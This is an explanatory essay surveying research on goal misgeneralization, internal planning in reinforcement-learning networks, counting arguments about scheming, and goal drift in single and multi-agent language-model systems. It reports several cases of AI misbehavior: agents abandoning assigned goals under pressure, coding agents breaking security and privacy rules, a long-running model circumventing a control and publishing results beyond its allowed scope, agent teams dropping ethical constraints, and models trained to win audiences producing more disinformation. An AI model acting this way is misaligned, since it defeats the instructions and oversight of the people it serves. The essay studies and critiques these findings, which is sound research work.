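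Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 theory of animal conditioning suggests why a few exceptions can matter so much. In the theory, an animal adds up the values of all the cues present, compares the total with the reward, and adjusts each cue's value by a fraction of the difference. Suppose this fraction, the step size, is 0.4 for the end of the level and 0.1 for the coin, which is harder to recognize. If the two always appear together with a reward of 1, their values settle at 0.8 and 0.2. The total is then correct, so the animal learns nothing more about the coin. But if some levels have the end without the coin, others have the coin without the end, and only the coin is rewarded, the values keep changing until the coin's is 1 and the end's is 0. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this theory, along with research on gradient starvation,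 a similar effect in neural networks. Real networks are more complicated, as the maze agents show.

Ordinary training may still miss the exceptions if they are very rare. Suppose a coin is worth 1 and is at the end of the level in all but one of 1,000 levels. An agent that always runs to the end averages 0.999 and a perfect agent averages 1, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average could produce either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes judging an agent by its largest regret on any level instead of its average result. Regret is the gap between the agent's result on a level and the best possible result. The runner's largest regret is 1 and the perfect agent's is 0, so a method that keeps the largest regret small has to reject the runner.

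The paper proves a result of this kind in a formal model and tests it in grid worlds. The standard method of training on randomized levels produced goal misgeneralization. Existing methods based on regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy they were designed to find. Such methods can help only if the level generator can produce a level that separates the two goals. A developer who never thought of moving the coin might not have included that option. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurants for its user's meetings. Nobody could have varied the training data to cover every condition that happened to be constant at the time.

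### Competent behavior without internal search

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization entirely by what a model does and what it could do after a little further tuning. In the new situation, the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal but behave in a way that fits some other goal instead. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want anything. The capability requirement separates these cases from ordinary breakdowns. In one game, an agent had learned to follow an expert bot that visited colored spheres in the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and lost more points than an agent acting at random would have.

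The CoinRun agents' behavior can be explained without search. Langosco and colleagues used networks with no memory of earlier moments. Such a network could behave in much the same way by moving right when the way is clear and jumping when something blocks it, without comparing plans. The experiments don't rule out some brief search within a single decision, but Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

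A definition based on behavior makes it easy to find a goal after the fact, since almost any behavior fits some goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore also propose a statistical test. It compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable it is if the agent is following fixed reactions to its immediate surroundings. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths for the test, and note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

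How much harm a wrong goal can do still depends on whether the network searches. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate model of the reward. If its model of the reward is wrong, a better model of the world would make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

The language-model cases in Shah and colleagues' paper are less convincing than the games. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked "What's 6?" They interpret this as a goal of asking at least one question, but the model may have been copying the form of the examples. Their other case is InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting although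 OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. The people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the training signal may have favored such answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can receive a faulty goal and also generalize it badly, so InstructGPT could have both problems.

Shah and colleagues also warn that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. The examples show that it can happen, but not how often it happens in systems that developers build for other reasons.

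### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The best evidence that training can produce internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers had suspected that a kind of network called DRC plans its moves, partly because it solves more puzzles when given extra time to compute. Its training is model-free, meaning that nobody gives it a simulator of the game or a planning procedure.

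*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity which way the agent would later push a box off each square. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network was representing its future moves. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when a promising route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent by changing these representations.

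*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a DRC network. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers found that 59 of these hold the plan. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. When they erased what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the channels for box and agent movements made the agent take a different move, chosen by the researchers, in 88.1% of attempts.

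The network extends each path one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path replace it. The researchers strengthened the connections that extend the paths, which enabled an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of connections in four other networks they had trained separately.

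These studies show that reward alone can produce a network that builds plans, revises them and acts on them. It is less certain that the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires an objective inside the network for ranking the options. Some channels mark the targets, and stronger paths suppress weaker ones. This lets the network choose between plans, but it is hard to identify a separate part that contains the objective. The plans also serve the purpose the researchers rewarded, so they are not evidence of a wrong mesa-objective.

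The evidence for search and the evidence for wrong goals therefore come from different networks. Researchers could test for both in one network by training a DRC agent on puzzles whose targets always lie along one wall, then moving the targets and reading the plan channels. If the agent still planned routes to the empty wall, it would clearly be searching for the wrong thing. Even then, the result might not apply to language models. Sokoban has varied levels and the DRC network has a memory, both of which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favor search. The network's channels also match the squares of the board unusually neatly.

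### How much does the number of possible goals matter?

Hubinger and colleagues give a more general reason to expect wrong objectives. If many objectives fit the training data equally well, there are many ways to be pseudo-aligned and few to be robustly aligned, so they conclude that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of this reasoning, which is that when we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

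Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a version of this argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed in a report. His version is about scheming, where an AI system pretends to share people's aims while it plans to gain power. Schemers could have many different goals, so there seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers. Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never work on new data. Suppose a network must sort 20 pictures into two groups and trains on ten of them. There are 1,024 ways to label the other ten and only one is correct, so by counting alone the network should almost never get them all right. But networks often do well on new pictures, because training doesn't pick at random among all the rules that fit the training pictures.

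One reply is that researchers had to work hard to find methods that generalize well. Before they did, it was reasonable to expect failure, and perhaps nobody has yet found methods that do the same for goals. This is a fair point about a wholly unfamiliar technique. But anyone who makes it accepts that the counting argument loses its force once we know something about how training behaves, and we now know quite a lot.

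Other defenders drop the strict count and argue only that many different goals would do well in training, so we should take each kind seriously unless we have a particular reason to dismiss it. This is more reasonable, but it gives us little idea of how likely any kind is. Someone could have used the same loose argument to predict, wrongly, that networks would fail on new pictures.

The CoinRun experiments suggest that both sides should pay less attention to how many goals fit the training data. Langosco and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, and the agents consistently made the same mistake. If training had picked at random among those goals, the agents should have ended up with different ones. Training is evidently strongly biased toward some goals, as Belrose and Pope's objection implies, but here it was biased toward the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues'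 other argument, that a proxy may be simpler and need less computation, fits this result and does not depend on the number of goals. It has to be tested separately for each kind of system, because what is simple for one network may be hard for another.

None of this makes scheming likely. A CoinRun agent that ignores a coin has learned an easy rule that worked in training. A schemer would also have to understand that it was in training and care about what happened afterwards, and these games required neither.

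## Do AI agents drift from the goals they are given?

The agents that ran past the coin had learned their goal only from a reward. A language-model agent usually also has a goal written in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of everything the model reads. Researchers can therefore check whether the agent still follows these instructions after hundreds of steps. The experiments described here involve no further training, so only the model's context changes. The context is the text the model reads before each step, including the record of its own work. An agent that departs from its instructions may have taken up another goal, but it may also be imitating earlier text, overlooking an instruction, or no longer pursuing any goal consistently.

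### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. At each step, which represents one quarter, the agent receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It has tools for buying and selling stocks and looking up each company's carbon emissions. The system prompt sets one of two goals, maximizing profit or minimizing emissions. These goals conflict because the fast-growing stocks also have high emissions.

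The researchers then pushed the agent towards the other goal without telling it to change its goal. It read news about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy clients and staff, and coworkers distracted it with technical questions. Once it began to buy the wrong stocks, it also read articles that praised the fund's new direction.

Arike and colleagues measured drift through action as

φ_b − φ_e

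where φ is the share of the available money that the agent invested in line with its goal. The b stands for a comparison run without pressure and the e for the run under test. If the shares are 80 and 60 percent, the score is 0.2. A second score, for drift through inaction, measures how much of the final portfolio is still in stocks that the agent should have sold, again relative to a comparison run. Both scores go from 0 to 1.

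All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted over 30 quarters when the prompt simply stated the goal. Their action scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Nearly all of the drift disappeared when the agent was instructed, in a few added sentences, that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other.

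Much of the drift under the simple prompt may therefore have come from how the agent interpreted its instructions. If clients complain about pollution, a fund manager told to maximize profit could reasonably conclude that reducing pollution is also one of the fund's goals. The comparison runs also used the stricter prompt throughout, so the scores under the simple prompt include any effect of the wording alone.

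### Returning from a temporary goal

Another version of the task is closer to Hendrycks's worry about subgoals. The system prompt gave low emissions as the goal but told the agent to maximize profit until the fund had $5 billion under management, because a fund of that size could make large environmental investments. The agent was then to put its whole budget into low-emission stocks at once and sell the high-emission ones. It had to check the fund's size itself to know when to switch.

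The researchers fixed the length of the profit phase in advance, at between 2 and 64 quarters, and made sure the agent ended it with more than 95 percent of its portfolio in profitable stocks. They then watched it for ten more quarters. Like the devaluation test on rats, this tested whether the agent would keep pursuing profit after profit had served its purpose.

The agents drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without pressure from emails or news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better. Its action score never rose above zero in 240 runs, with and without pressure, even when the preceding record was about 86,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. But all 20 runs in each condition continued from a single record of the model's profit phase, so one unusual record could have affected the whole set.

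Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks, but it left more of its old ones unsold after longer profit phases. An agent that had come to value profit for its own sake would also buy profitable stocks, so this looks more like an agent that has switched goals but not sold everything it held under the previous one.

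The best evidence of a changed goal is the agents' answers when asked what their goal is. At the end of the runs that combined the switch with pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the right goal, whereas GPT-4o mini usually named profit or a mixture of profit and the right goal. This rules out the explanation that GPT-4o mini could identify the right goal and was merely careless in pursuing it. But a model's answer also depends on its context, and a model that imitates a long record of seeking profit will probably name profit as its goal.

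### Distance, imitation and reasoning

Arike and colleagues ran three further tests to find the cause of the drift. In the first, they replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower, so the distance between the instructions and the agent's next step explains little by itself. This is evidence against simple forgetting, but it isn't decisive, because a model can ignore a repeated token more easily than the many details in a real record, which compete for its attention.

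In the second test, the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. An agent that copied the pattern would answer with more nonsense, buy nothing and receive the highest possible drift score. Scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original task tended to drift most here too. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers treat them as only suggestive. Even so, a high drift score does not require a rival goal, because an agent that produced only random strings would receive one, and nobody would infer that it had acquired the goal of producing them.

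In the third test, each model continued from the other's record. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks before, but sometimes did after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual differences could have been due to chance, and a large gap between the two models remained whichever record they had.

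### Drift inherited from another model

That last result matters more now that companies often replace one model with another mid-project. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task with GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested Gemini and Claude with and without extended reasoning before each step. Under pressure alone, and with a strict prompt, these models showed practically no drift in 30 quarters.

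The researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten quarters. Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning kept drifting, usually further than before. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude generally identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to the goal consistently. These results all come from one GPT-4o mini record, and most models' results varied considerably from run to run.

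This study used a drift score that can return to zero:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

A fund with 70 percent in the right stocks and 30 percent in the wrong ones scores 0.3, and it scores 0 once the agent has moved all the money into the right ones. So a model that takes over a bad portfolio can invest every new dollar correctly and still have a high score for years. This happened in the hardest version, where the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had run the fund for 32 quarters under a temporary goal and for ten more after that goal expired. Most models named the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero within ten quarters.

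Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly told the agent to use the entire budget. But "drift" seems the wrong word, since an agent that spends all its new money on the assigned goal is still pursuing that goal, if incompletely. The researchers' own test of the prompt supports this reading for at least one model. GPT-5 mini fell short when the prompt did not say that existing holdings were part of the budget, but did what was required when the prompt said so.

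They also had a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to call for low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning, Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. The models that failed kept their original goal because the record of their earlier actions influenced them more than the new instructions did.

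Obeying the system prompt over a user is evidently a different skill from resisting the influence of a model's own earlier actions. To test whether the models that give most weight to the system prompt also resist drift best, the researchers put a contradictory instruction in a user's message. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3 came next, although it had drifted in several other tests. Gemini mostly followed the user, although it had switched goals reliably when the prompt changed.

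The effect of an inherited record also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. After taking over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, every model except Qwen3 recovered well. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. Resistance to drift is not always good, since the models that recovered went back to ranking patients by insurance rather than medical need.

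### Instructions that conflict with trained values

In the emergency room, the pressure appealed to a value that developers train into models. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) directly tested this kind of pressure on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent received 12 programming requests in random order, along with a rule that favored one value over another. For instance, one rule was to skip a repeated security check to save time, and the opposite rule was to always run the check. In half the experiments, the code contained comments arguing against the rule. Some were friendly tips from a colleague, and others warned of fines and regulators.

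When the rule favored speed and the comments favored security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations at the start to violating the rule in every run by the ninth request, but it hardly drifted when the two were reversed. The pattern was similar for a rule that required the agent to pass on users' data without removing their identities. GPT-5 mini almost never broke that rule without comments and nearly always broke it with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy under pressure. Grok Code Fast 1 moved in the other direction and told the user that it was exporting the data "without anonymization."

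GPT-5 mini's preference for security came from training, so it presumably had that preference before it read the first comment. Its values therefore need not have changed during the run. The change was in whether the rule or the preference decided its behavior. Some of the comments also contained relevant new information. A programmer who read that auditors had banned the practice required by the rule would probably stop and ask someone, but the agent had to choose between two options, and the scoring excluded steps where it refused.

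One rule told the agent to write passwords directly into the code. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it more and more often, even in runs where no comments argued against it. The researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, look for signs that an agent had planned its violations. It found them for GPT-5 mini in the speed experiment but not in these password runs, so the agents may just have failed to follow the rule.

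A simple extension of the experiment could show whether the comments had a lasting effect on GPT-5 mini. After the ninth request, the researchers could delete the comments from the code and the agent's context, then give it 12 more requests. If it went back to obeying the rule, it had been responding to the arguments in the comments. If it kept breaking the rule, it was most likely imitating its own earlier code, and the researchers could test this by replacing that code with compliant code.

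### Breakdowns in a vending business

An agent can also stray far from its task when it has no competing goal. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Every part of the job is easy, but a typical run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. Each model attempted the task five times, and one person did it once, for five hours.

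| | Average final worth | Final worth in worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Many of the bad runs began when the agent mistakenly tried to fill the machine on the morning a delivery was due, and got an error because the goods came later in the day. The agent only had to wait, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. In one o3-mini run, the model spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of using them.

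In the case that looks most like a subgoal taking over, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to replace selling snacks with getting a refund. It wrongly decided that a supplier had kept its money without sending the goods, and emailed him increasingly wild legal threats every day while the goods sat in storage. A refund is a sensible subgoal for an agent that has paid for goods and not received them. Haiku's mistake was checking the storage only once. A run by Gemini 2.0 Flash suggests that correcting such a belief can be enough to get an agent back to work. The model had given up on the business, but started selling again after it noticed the date on a delivery email and realized that the goods had come.

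Memory limits do not explain the breakdowns well. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, though they could keep notes. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after this memory filled up, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Nine averages are too few to establish much, but Backlund and Petersson also varied the memory size directly in tests with GPT-4o mini and found that agents with more memory did worse.

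The final balance cannot show whether an agent had a false belief or changed its goal, and the researchers learned about the deliveries only by reading the logs. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending sites, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed. It also notes that Vending-Bench now has a successor that lasts a simulated year.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

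The vending agents failed in different ways on different attempts, and sometimes did very well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, developed a measure of this. They give a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose two agents must keep all their money out of high-emission stocks, and each runs the fund four times (the numbers are invented).

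| | Share in high-emission stocks | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second agent | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The two agents have the same total error. Running the task again would probably give the second a better result, but it would never help the first.

Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Inconsistency accounted for a larger share of the models' errors the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But the pattern also held among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate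 as shorter ones but their errors were more inconsistent.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The link with length may not be causal. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, inconsistency fell slightly for all except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning could therefore be a sign that a model is already having difficulty.

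A more basic problem is that the measure can't reliably show whether an agent has the wrong goal. Consistent errors can come from ignorance, as when a model gives the same wrong date every time. An agent can also be inconsistent between runs but pursue a single goal within each one. The second agent in the table may have pursued profit throughout its one bad run. Menon and colleagues found something similar when they changed the system prompt partway through, as nearly every run followed either the old goal or the new one completely. An agent that drifted in a quarter of its runs would count as highly incoherent, but that would not protect the fund's owner in those runs.

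In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. In effect, they deliberately trained a mesa-optimizer. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to stick to it over many steps. But the training data always demonstrated the right objective, so we can't tell from this experiment how often ordinary training would produce a wrong one. The researchers acknowledge a similar limitation, and expect bias to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing.

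### Newer models on longer tasks

Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and models have changed a great deal since then. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) followed newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, as they built browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls. The software condensed each agent's context several times, which gave the agent plenty of chances to lose the goal. A language model then reviewed a sample of steps from each quarter of the run. Between 96 and 100 percent of the sampled steps still served the game the agent was supposed to build, and at least 94 percent did on the largest tasks.

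On the large tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's steps that followed its own plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent in the last quarter, but all the sampled steps still served the goal. The extra work had typically been approved after the agent wrote the plan, so it counts as adaptation in the benchmark. This is good evidence against forgetting in these models, but weaker evidence about the other ways to drift, because the benchmark measures how well agents stay on a building task without a competing goal.

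Approval made the distinction easy here. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives. Evaluators have no standard criterion for deciding whether such an agent has adapted sensibly or drifted towards a misreading of its orders.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it published results outside the company, although its instructions were to share them only internally. A test of whether an agent sticks to its task would miss this kind of problem. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored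 limited use.

In that case the model had a second set of instructions, from the public benchmark it was working on, which told participants to publish. The conflict therefore resembled the one between the rule and the comments in the coding experiments. But the model pursued its task too far rather than drifting from it, and it would have received a perfect score on a measure like the one in the trading experiments, which tracks only progress towards the assigned goal. Menon and colleagues had raised a related concern, that agents which resist drift may also resist correction.

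OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within them for longer. But forgetting can't explain every case, because in another incident the model wrote openly that it was taking steps to get around a control.

OpenAI does not report how often such things happened at each stage of a run, and without that we can't tell whether the model drifted. An agent with a fixed 0.1 percent chance of overstepping its limits at each step would do so at least once in about 1 percent of ten-step tasks and about 63 percent of thousand-step tasks, without drifting. To show drift, a developer would need to find that the rate per step rises during a run, as it did for GPT-5 mini in the coding experiments.

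## Do groups of AI agents take up goals that nobody gave them?

Adding agents, like adding steps, gives a small risk more chances to occur, even if the agents never communicate and none of their goals change. A group has a problem of its own only if its members behave differently together than they would apart. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides such problems into single-agent failures that interaction makes more or less common, and failures that arise only between agents.

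Some researchers look for these effects by comparing a team of agents that splits up a job with a single agent that does all of it. Others look for preferences that a population has but its members lack, or train models to compete for an audience. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents provided an unplanned case in July 2026, when they attacked another company during a test that should have kept them apart.

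### Goals that change as agents delegate

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied more than 1,600 records of language-model teams in seven software frameworks. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they identified 14 kinds of failure and grouped them into poor system design, poor coordination between agents and weak checking of results. One is task derailment, which *LumiMAS* (2025) describes as deviation from the intended goal.

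Most of the failures on the list are forms of incompetence. A team that loses track of a conversation or stops too early has failed at its goal without taking up another. Derailment also isn't always the most common failure. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to its own agents, the rate of task derailment was 7.4 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for disobeying the task's instructions. A single agent can also drift from its task, so the list can't show how many failures came from working in a team.

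In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents that used the same model. They based ten consulting tasks on real enforcement actions by US agencies. In one, a regional bank wants to grow its profits, a problem that Countrywide Financial had solved through discriminatory lending. The team's agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and emailed one another until one of them wrote a proposal. There were also two programming tasks. One was to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, from a set in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

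With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the consulting tasks, another language model scored ethics from 1 to 7, based on principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and the single agents scored 2.92 points higher. This was partly because the single agents refused more tasks and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters, who judged 74 of the proposals, gave the teams 0.38 and the single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's scores were 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap.

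Splitting up the work was one cause. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that only made financial projections or searched the web did not. March and Simon gave much the same explanation for why members of a department lose sight of the larger goal. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed rules that filtered out suspicious articles, while the teams mostly relied on the predictions alone.

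Colleagues and reviewers often failed to correct the problem. In one run, an agent proposed a method that maximized misinformation, and its reviewer approved the method despite having written a more balanced one. In the consulting tasks, agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns, then stopped writing to those colleagues.

Excluding agents that object can change what a team does without changing any agent's values. In a hypothetical team of four, each agent refuses a task half the time, and the team carries on without those that refuse. If the agents decide independently, all four refuse only once in 16 times. Copies of one model would probably make the same decision more often than independent agents would, which would make the effect smaller.

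The teams had not taken up a new goal, though. They were better than single agents at the goal the client gave them, but they lost a constraint the model had learned in training. This is closer to subgoals that together fall short of the overall goal than to a department that works for its own budget. Hendrycks also worries that sub-agents might replace the overall goal with their own, but this experiment provides no evidence of that.

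The effect also depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in consulting shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap in the sepsis task almost disappeared. The single agents' scores hardly changed on these two tasks, so the gaps shrank because the teams improved. In the news task, teams and single agents improved equally, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, although GPT-5 mini's teams had trouble even sending emails in the right format.

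Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough, because a badly structured organization can fail even if its members are capable. But Shen and colleagues varied the structure, size and connections of 90 consulting teams and found that these made little difference to the ethics gap. Structure may affect whether a team can finish a task more than whether it keeps to its members' values.

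### A preference that no agent starts with

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues looked for a preference that a population has but its individual members don't. They used the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and each picks a name from a list. A pair succeeds if both agents pick the same name. Nobody told the agents which name to use, but the populations still settled on a shared one.

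An unbiased population choosing between two names should settle on each in about half of the runs. Populations settled on M over Q in all 40 runs, and they were just as consistent in choosing X over Y and Alice over Bob. Between F and J, they settled on F in 24 of 40 runs. Ashery and colleagues count this as a bias too, but 40 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 27 percent of the time.

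These results are surprising only if single agents have no preference. In a test with a list of ten names, single agents running Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference, but those running Llama 3 or 3.1 did. Some of the apparent collective bias could therefore be individual bias that the group magnified.

A group can also develop a preference when no agent starts with one. Suppose that half the agents first pick Q and half pick M. After a mismatch, agents that picked Q switch 30 percent of the time and agents that picked M switch 20 percent of the time (invented numbers). If p is the share of agents picking M, the share in the next round is

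p + 0.3p(1 − p) − 0.2p(1 − p) = p + 0.1p(1 − p)

In a large population, the share rises from 0.5 to 0.525 after one round and passes 0.99 after about 45 rounds. A test of the agents' first choices would show no preference, because the difference lies in how they react to a mismatch. That reaction is still a property of individual agents, so testing it in single agents could have predicted what the group would do.

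Most populations kept their convention once they had one, and other agents could overturn it only if enough of them insisted on the other name. This fits the definition of an emergent goal, since the population reliably reached an outcome that nobody had assigned. But the agents only had to match, and any name would do, so the game does not show whether a population would give up an assigned goal to keep a convention.

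Debates between models are a harder test, because only one answer is right. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes research in which the pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views. In that case, the group's tendency to agree did work against its assigned goal of finding the right answer.

### Training on the messages that win

Competition can favor a trait even if no developer wants it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote competing messages about each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict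 what the audience would think of each message.

This procedure meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection. The messages vary, the audience prefers some of them, and training makes later messages resemble the preferred ones. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the models' messages about products, candidates and stories that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found a problem.

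| Model and problem | Before training | Trained on winners | Also trained on audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresented products | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Qwen, election disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Qwen, social media disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Llama, misrepresented products | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Llama, election disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Llama, social media disinformation | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

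El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior, and both increased in both models. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, which is the paper's headline figure of a 188.6 percent increase. In a test set of 1,024 stories, that is a rise from about 17 posts to about 49.

El and Zou interpret the results as a trade-off in which a model wins by giving up some of its alignment. Their data only partly support this. After training on winning pitches, Qwen misrepresented products more often but won only 50.08 percent of its contests against the untrained version, so the extra misrepresentation gave it almost no advantage. Llama's social media posts won more often after training and contained less disinformation.

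Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. But the share of pitches that misrepresented the product had increased by only about 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain a 6-point advantage, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better writing. A developer might therefore be able to filter out the false claims and keep most of the gain.

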